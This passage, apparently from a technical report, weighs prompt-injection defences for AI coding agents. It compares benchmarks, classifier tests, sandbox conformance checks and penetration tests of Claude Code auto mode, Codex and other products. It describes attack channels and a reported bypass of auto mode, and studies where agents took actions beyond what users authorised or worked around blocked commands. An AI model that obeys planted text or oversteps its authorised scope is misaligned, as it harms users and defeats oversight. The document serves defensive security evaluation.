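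### Whether a coding agent can satisfy the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler guide for people who build agents. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

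An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but it covers more than theft, because deleting files or breaking a server also changes state.

Read literally, the rule is hard on coding agents, since editing a file changes state. A developer has three ways to comply, each with a cost:

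| What the agent gives up | How it could work | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only text from approved authors | It can't read public issues or most package documentation |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It works on public code in a disposable environment with no secrets | It can't work on a company's private code |
| Changing state and communicating | It works offline on a copy, and a person reviews the result before anyone uses it | It can't install packages or test against live services |

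Meta's own coding example excludes untrustworthy input. The agent works on internal systems and reads only material that passes a filter based on who wrote it, and people check for material the filter wrongly rejects. This could suit a large company with its own package server. For the planted issue, a developer could also describe the bug to the agent in their own words, which is tedious but effective.

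Working offline on a copy is probably the most practical choice for private code. It complies only if edits to the copy don't count as changing state, and it depends on somebody reading the result properly.

An agent can also change its combination of capabilities partway through a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that uses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. This blocks data theft, but any planted text the agent read online stays in its prompt and can affect the code it writes after the switch.

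The rule hinders Flowsh most on tasks that combine private data with untrusted text. Without approvals, Flowsh completed six of 27 runs of such tasks, compared with all 24 runs of office and software tasks whose data was either all trusted or all public. With an ideal person to approve exceptions, the six rose to 21. Real people are far from ideal approvers, and Meta itself cites a user blindly confirming a warning as an example of how a compliant design can fail.

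A coding agent can satisfy the Rule of Two for many jobs, but not for the common job of fixing a publicly reported bug in private code while connected to the network.

### Likelihood and damage

Some people make a decent case that models now resist injection well enough to make strict limits unnecessary. On one benchmark, single attacks on a recent Claude model almost never work. Nakibly and Babo found that hidden attacks on GitHub are rare. Strict limits also interrupt work every day, and frustrated developers may turn off all their protections.

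Willison's objection to imperfect filters applies here too, because attackers look for the few attempts that get through. Even unskilled attackers can succeed through repetition. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success. Anthropic measured a roughly similar rate, 5–6%, for attackers with 100 adaptive tries.

Both sides are partly right, and a rough calculation shows when each is. Anthropic treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says that better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents gain more access. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements. They describe a company whose agents meet planted text from 100 attackers a year:

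| Situation | Chance that each attacker succeeds | Damage per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no limits | 10% | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Strong model, no limits, one attempt each | 0.1% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Strong model, no limits, persistent attackers | 5% | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Strong model, tight limits, persistent attackers | 5% | $5,000 | $25,000 |

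If tight limits cost this company $200,000 a year in lost work, they save less than they cost against attackers who try once and move on, but more than ten times their cost against persistent attackers. So the disagreement is largely about who is attacking and what the agent can reach. A hobbyist with public code and no valuable credentials can reasonably rely on the model. A large technology company should expect persistent attacks, since attackers on GitHub already single out such companies' projects.

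The expected loss of $50,000 a year is an average. Here it means losing $500,000 about once a decade, which a small company might not survive. The $5,000 figure is also optimistic, because it depends on someone catching any bad code before it reaches customers.

The damage a prompt injection could do is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood that it succeeds. A developer can list the files, credentials and sites that an agent can reach, and can remove its access to some of them. Estimates of the likelihood come from tests of known attacks, and can become outdated as soon as someone finds a new approach.

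## How the protection is measured

Anyone who tests a restricted mode needs at least three measurements:

- The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal.
- The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that the mode refuses.
- Task completion is the share of ordinary jobs that the agent still finishes with the mode on.

A good score on only one of these measures means little, because an agent that refuses every action will never leak a secret, and a mode that never blocks anything has a false-block rate of zero.

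*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good score for preventing harm or for avoiding mistaken blocks can be misleading on its own. It uses 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a project's tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking that command is always a mistake. Qwen3Guard, a safety-filter model, blocked nothing in either version, and 67.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A reviewer model that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe versions.

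Their own system, Caper, did much better, reducing harm to 7.8% while blocking 1.0% of the twins. It runs each command in a sandbox, gives a reviewer model a short report of what the command did, and undoes the command if the reviewer rejects it. However, Wu and colleagues designed both the system and the test, and they built Caper to find hidden damage.

Task completion has to be measured separately because a blocked agent may find another route or never finish. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 cases of ordinary indirect injection. Attacks succeeded in seven of them (23.3%) against Codex with GPT-5.4 and in five (16.7%) against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Code also completed only 36.7% of its tasks under attack, compared with 70.0% for Codex, and an agent that gets less done may have fewer chances to do harm.

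Even a low false-block rate per action can affect a noticeable share of sessions. Anthropic reported in March that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, about 10% of sessions with 25 harmless actions would include at least one false block, assuming the blocks are independent. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". It may be, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure, so someone would have to review the blocked actions to find out.

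### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and whole products

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks that testers use unchanged on every system. One example is *CodeIPI*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has 35 coding tasks with planted instructions and 10 without. Fixed sets are easy to rerun and make models easy to compare, but *CodeIPI* is small. No model raised a false alarm on the ten clean tasks, but a model that wrongly objected to a quarter of all clean tasks would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

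An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works. This is closer to what a determined criminal would do than running a fixed set of attacks, and defences usually perform worse against it. Fixed sets also become less informative with age, since vendors can train their models on published attacks.

CodeIPI tests a model in a generic agent with two tools, inside a container with no network. It doesn't test the sandbox, permission rules or reviewer in a product such as Codex. Anyone testing such a product has to state its version, model, permission mode and any changed settings, because each can affect the result.

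Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in the official Claude Code program, but with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from Z.ai, as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. In this configuration, 62.7% of the tasks with hidden damage ended in harm. When they replaced the classifier with Caper and kept the same two models, the figure fell to 6.9%. This is a fair comparison of two ways to review a command, but the 62.7% isn't a failure rate for the product that Anthropic's customers use, which runs on Anthropic's own models.

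The success of an attack also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested poisoned code repositories with different requests. Asking the agent to run the project's tests gave the highest attack success rate in all four combinations of agent and model. A benchmark with few requests of that kind would therefore make every product look safer.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

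When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it published a comparison with Codex. It had commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to attack both products with 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm a real user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for a total of 720 attempts.

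| Product and model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | None |
| Claude Code with the latest Claude models | `bypassPermissions` | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

The second row shows that attacks on the Claude models almost never worked even with auto mode off. If Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of the three models, a 0.09% success rate means about two of 2,160 attempts worked, so auto mode had only about two attacks to stop. The evaluation is good evidence that these models resist this kind of attack, but very weak evidence about auto mode itself.

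Auto-review had more attacks to stop. The percentages correspond to 137 successful attacks in Full Access and 42 with Auto-review, a drop of about 70%. Codex had the worse score, but its results are much clearer evidence that a restricted mode helps. Some of the drop may come from the sandbox, which Full Access also removes.

Testers can measure how much protection a mode adds by assuming that the model has already failed to resist an attack, as Kim and colleagues did with Flowsh. A similar test of auto mode would be more useful than another set of attacks that the model resists.

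The attacks had also been optimised beforehand against Claude Opus 4.7, and they were new to all the tested models. An attacker targeting Claude Code today would develop attacks against the current model with auto mode on, and might do much better.

Both products used a browser through the same custom MCP tools, which Trajectory Labs wrote. The evaluation didn't cover the further safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, which fits poorly with presenting them as evidence for auto mode. The setup may also have put Codex at a disadvantage. Its main protection is its sandbox, which presumably had little effect because MCP tools run outside it, and the OpenAI models did worse on browser tasks.

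Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure was already out of date. Anthropic published no false-block or task-completion rates from the evaluation, so the amount of work lost to either mode remains unknown.

### What no successes in 720 attempts can prove

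An attack that never succeeds in a test may still succeed occasionally in use. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. With 720 failed attempts, the bound is about 3/720, or 0.42%.

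Ten runs of one scenario aren't fully independent, because they share the same planted text and task. A model that ignores the text once will probably ignore it again. If the ten runs provide no more information than one, the test has only 72 independent attempts and the bound is 3/72, or about 4.2%. The right figure is probably between that and the 0.42% bound for 720 independent runs.

The same problem affects the comparison with Codex. The 42 successful attacks on Codex could come from five scenarios that worked almost every time or from 42 that worked once each, and Anthropic doesn't report which. If all 720 attempts are independent, the 95% range for Codex is about 4.3% to 7.8%, well above the upper bound for the Claude models. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the range is about 2% to 14%, which overlaps with the 0% to 4.2% range for the Claude models.

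Neither bound applies to other kinds of attack. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), all 140 hand-written browser injections failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which gives an upper bound of about 2% by the rule of three. When the same two models loaded skill files containing attacks during coding tasks, the most effective method succeeded in all 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. The average success rates across methods were lower, at 33.3% and 66.8%, but the highest rates are more relevant because attackers can choose their method.

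### An independent attack on auto mode

Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode 80% of the time, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. A commenter on the forum Lobsters objected that this wasn't classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from a website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", meaning that the harm came from the agent's working environment.

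This result and the Trajectory Labs result can both be true. Trajectory Labs measured how often a prepared set of attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for a single attack that did. A defence can stop all 72 scenarios in a set and still have a gap elsewhere. Once someone finds the gap, the same attack will probably work repeatedly. The 80% figure is the success rate of one attack, not the share of all attacks that get past auto mode, and the zero applies only to the 72 scenarios tested.

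The tests also covered different weaknesses. The 72 scenarios used planted instructions to redirect the model. If the objection is right, Rehberger's attack didn't need to redirect the model, so resistance to planted instructions gave little protection against it. A benchmark limited to prompt injection would then leave the attack out. Willison endorsed Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox.

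### Tests of the classifier

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier more directly. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. This presumably removed most of the effect of the model's own resistance, which had largely determined the Trajectory Labs results.

Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested it with a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

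The held-out set makes this result much more convincing, because Anthropic couldn't have achieved it just by blocking the attacks it had been shown. The retest also revealed new misses, which a vendor checking only its own fixes could overlook. Out of 100 attacks, about six of the 12 originally missed would still get through, along with about two of the 88 that the classifier used to catch. Anthropic doesn't report whether the improved classifier blocks more harmless actions. It cautions that the 7% applies to deliberately malicious attacks, not ordinary use.

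The choice of test cases can greatly change a miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode and found that it missed 81% of harmful actions, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test. The researchers involved no attacker and gave Claude Code 128 requests that could be misunderstood, such as cancelling old jobs on a system where other people also had jobs.

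| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond what the user had authorised | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Within what the user had authorised | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode also blocked 19.8% of the harmless actions, about 50 times Anthropic's figure of 0.4%. Anthropic measured its rate on everyday work by its staff, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Both rates are correct for the kind of work they were measured on.

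Part of the gap comes from the test environment. Auto mode doesn't send ordinary edits in the project folder to the classifier, and in this test, files in that folder represented outside systems such as cloud storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file instead. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. In a real company, deleting stored data would usually take a command or a web request, which the classifier would review. However, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it reviewed.

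The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks off, a difference of only four tasks out of 128. For vague requests like these, a developer would probably gain more from writing a clearer instruction than from turning on auto mode.

### Single and repeated attempts

If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With Claude Opus 4.7's attack success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt, the formula gives 9.5% for 100 attempts, compared with the 5–6% that Anthropic reports when the attacker can adapt. Both of Anthropic's figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks.

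The measured rate is lower even though an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who doesn't. One likely explanation is that the scenarios vary in difficulty. Suppose 6% of them are weak, with a 1.7% chance of success on each attempt, and the rest are immune. The average for one attempt is still about 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each, the attacker would have succeeded in about 5% of all scenarios, and could never exceed 6%. A developer whose project resembles one of the weak scenarios would face a far higher risk than the average.

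The formula also shows how much risk the Trajectory Labs result leaves open:

| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as for Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's test | 1% | 10% |
| 0.42%, the upper bound from 720 attempts | 4% | 34% |
| 4.2%, the upper bound from 72 scenarios | 35% | 99% |

The last two rows show the worst rates that the data can't rule out, for an attacker who tries a new, independent attack each time. They are not predictions, and the true rates may be far lower.

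An attacker can spread 100 attempts across many developers. Text planted in a popular package gives the attacker another attempt each time a developer's agent reads it, so the attack can be worthwhile even if its success rate seems negligible to each developer.

### Checking that a sandbox blocks what it should

Testers can check a rule that blocks a file by trying to open the file and seeing whether the attempt fails, so they don't need to estimate a success rate. This is called conformance testing because it checks whether the software conforms to its stated rules.

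Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock with six forbidden actions, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, and four permitted ones. The permitted actions are necessary because a sandbox that blocked everything would pass all six checks of forbidden actions.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran similar checks before every trial of a coding agent. They tried each forbidden action directly, tried to get around the limit, and confirmed that permitted actions still worked. If a required check failed, they discarded the trial and started again with a new sandbox. Developers could run a simpler version by trying to read a dummy secret and contact an unlisted site at the start of a session. This would reveal a sandbox that had failed to start, which is easy to miss in Claude Code's default configuration.

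Passing a test once is much stronger evidence for a kernel-enforced restriction than for a model, because the kernel applies the same rule every time, and running the same check 720 times would add almost nothing. But testers check only the routes they have thought of. Claude Cowork's original network limit, for example, would have passed an ordinary conformance test despite allowing data theft through Anthropic's API. Wang and Zheng also exclude some threats, including flaws in the kernel.

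### What penetration tests add

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system by any route they can find. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two such tests that IBM researchers carried out in 2025. The researchers tested an assistant that fixed bugs reported on GitHub and a product that let customers build their own agents. In both tests, they ran their own code on the servers that hosted the agents.

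Most of the problems they found were outside the model. Containers were poorly isolated and could contact outside servers. In the second product, the container held certificates and details of internal services. Its stored data could also persist between sessions, so one customer might see another's files. The first company's monitoring software didn't flag the agent's behaviour because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

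The GitHub assistant had an allowlist of commands, which its developers had based on the commands that agents often used in benchmarks. Some of these could do more than the developers had realised. A conformance test could have confirmed that the list worked as written without revealing this mistake. When a user assigned a bug report to the assistant, the developers also treated this as consent to anything it then did, although the report could contain text that the user couldn't see.

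The tests also showed how an attacker could adapt. The assistant was public and gave detailed feedback even after failed attacks, so anyone could practise on their own project before attacking a more valuable one. A fixed set of attacks doesn't measure this kind of adaptation.

Penetration tests are limited because they produce a list of faults instead of an attack success rate, and the list depends on the testers' skill and time. Eykholt and colleagues had access to the first product's code, which sped up their work, though they think a determined attacker could have learned similar things without it. Two products are also too few to represent the industry. Even so, a recent penetration test of the whole product is probably more useful to a company choosing an agent than a more precise attack success rate.

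### What the 2026 benchmarks leave out

Several benchmarks from 2026 compare restrictions or products, but each covers only part of the question:

| Test | What it compares | Security | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Auto mode, Auto-review and the two products' unrestricted modes | Success of prepared injection attacks | Not published |
| Wu and colleagues | Auto mode and other ways of reviewing commands | Harm from attacks, mistakes and dangerous requests | False blocks and completed tasks |
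| Ji and colleagues | Auto mode and `bypassPermissions` | Actions beyond the user's request, with no attacker | False blocks and completed tasks |
| Davidovich and colleagues | Twelve pairs of model and harness under the same limits | Not measured | Completed tasks and money spent |

Davidovich and colleagues give the most detailed account of how restrictions affect task completion and cost. They ran each agent on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions, then with a network allowlist, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. All 12 pairings of model and agent completed fewer tasks and cost more under these restrictions. The completion rate for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. For Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, the completion rate fell by 18.3 points and the cost per task rose by 21%.

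Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict limits. On the other 82, average completion fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents usually failed by running out of time or producing wrong solutions, often after trying to rebuild something the limits had blocked. They rarely gave up early. A false-block rate alone wouldn't measure this extra work. However, the agents weren't told about the limits. A product's own restricted mode might reduce completion less if its error messages explained what was blocked, as Cursor's do.

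Comparing security across products is harder because their modes restrict different things. Wu and colleagues left out Codex's reviewer because, in the default sandbox, most of the harm in their tasks would occur inside the workspace and never reach the reviewer. Changing the sandbox would allow a comparison, but it would no longer test Codex as people use it. A better comparison would run each product with its recommended settings and judge the outcome, including whether private data escaped and whether the agent finished the job.

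*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tested ten permission configurations across four products, and none stopped its attacks. However, the attacks came from a compromised service between the agent and its model, not from text the agent read.

None of these tests combines an adaptive attacker, several products in their recommended modes, and all three measurements. They also leave out Antigravity's strict mode, so there is little basis for comparing it with the modes in Codex or Claude Code.

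Another gap is that test settings differ from real ones. Researchers usually choose a configuration for the experiment, while developers add allowed sites, approved commands and exceptions over many months. Anthropic already tracks its users' permission rules, so it could repeat the Trajectory Labs evaluation with a sample of the configurations people use.
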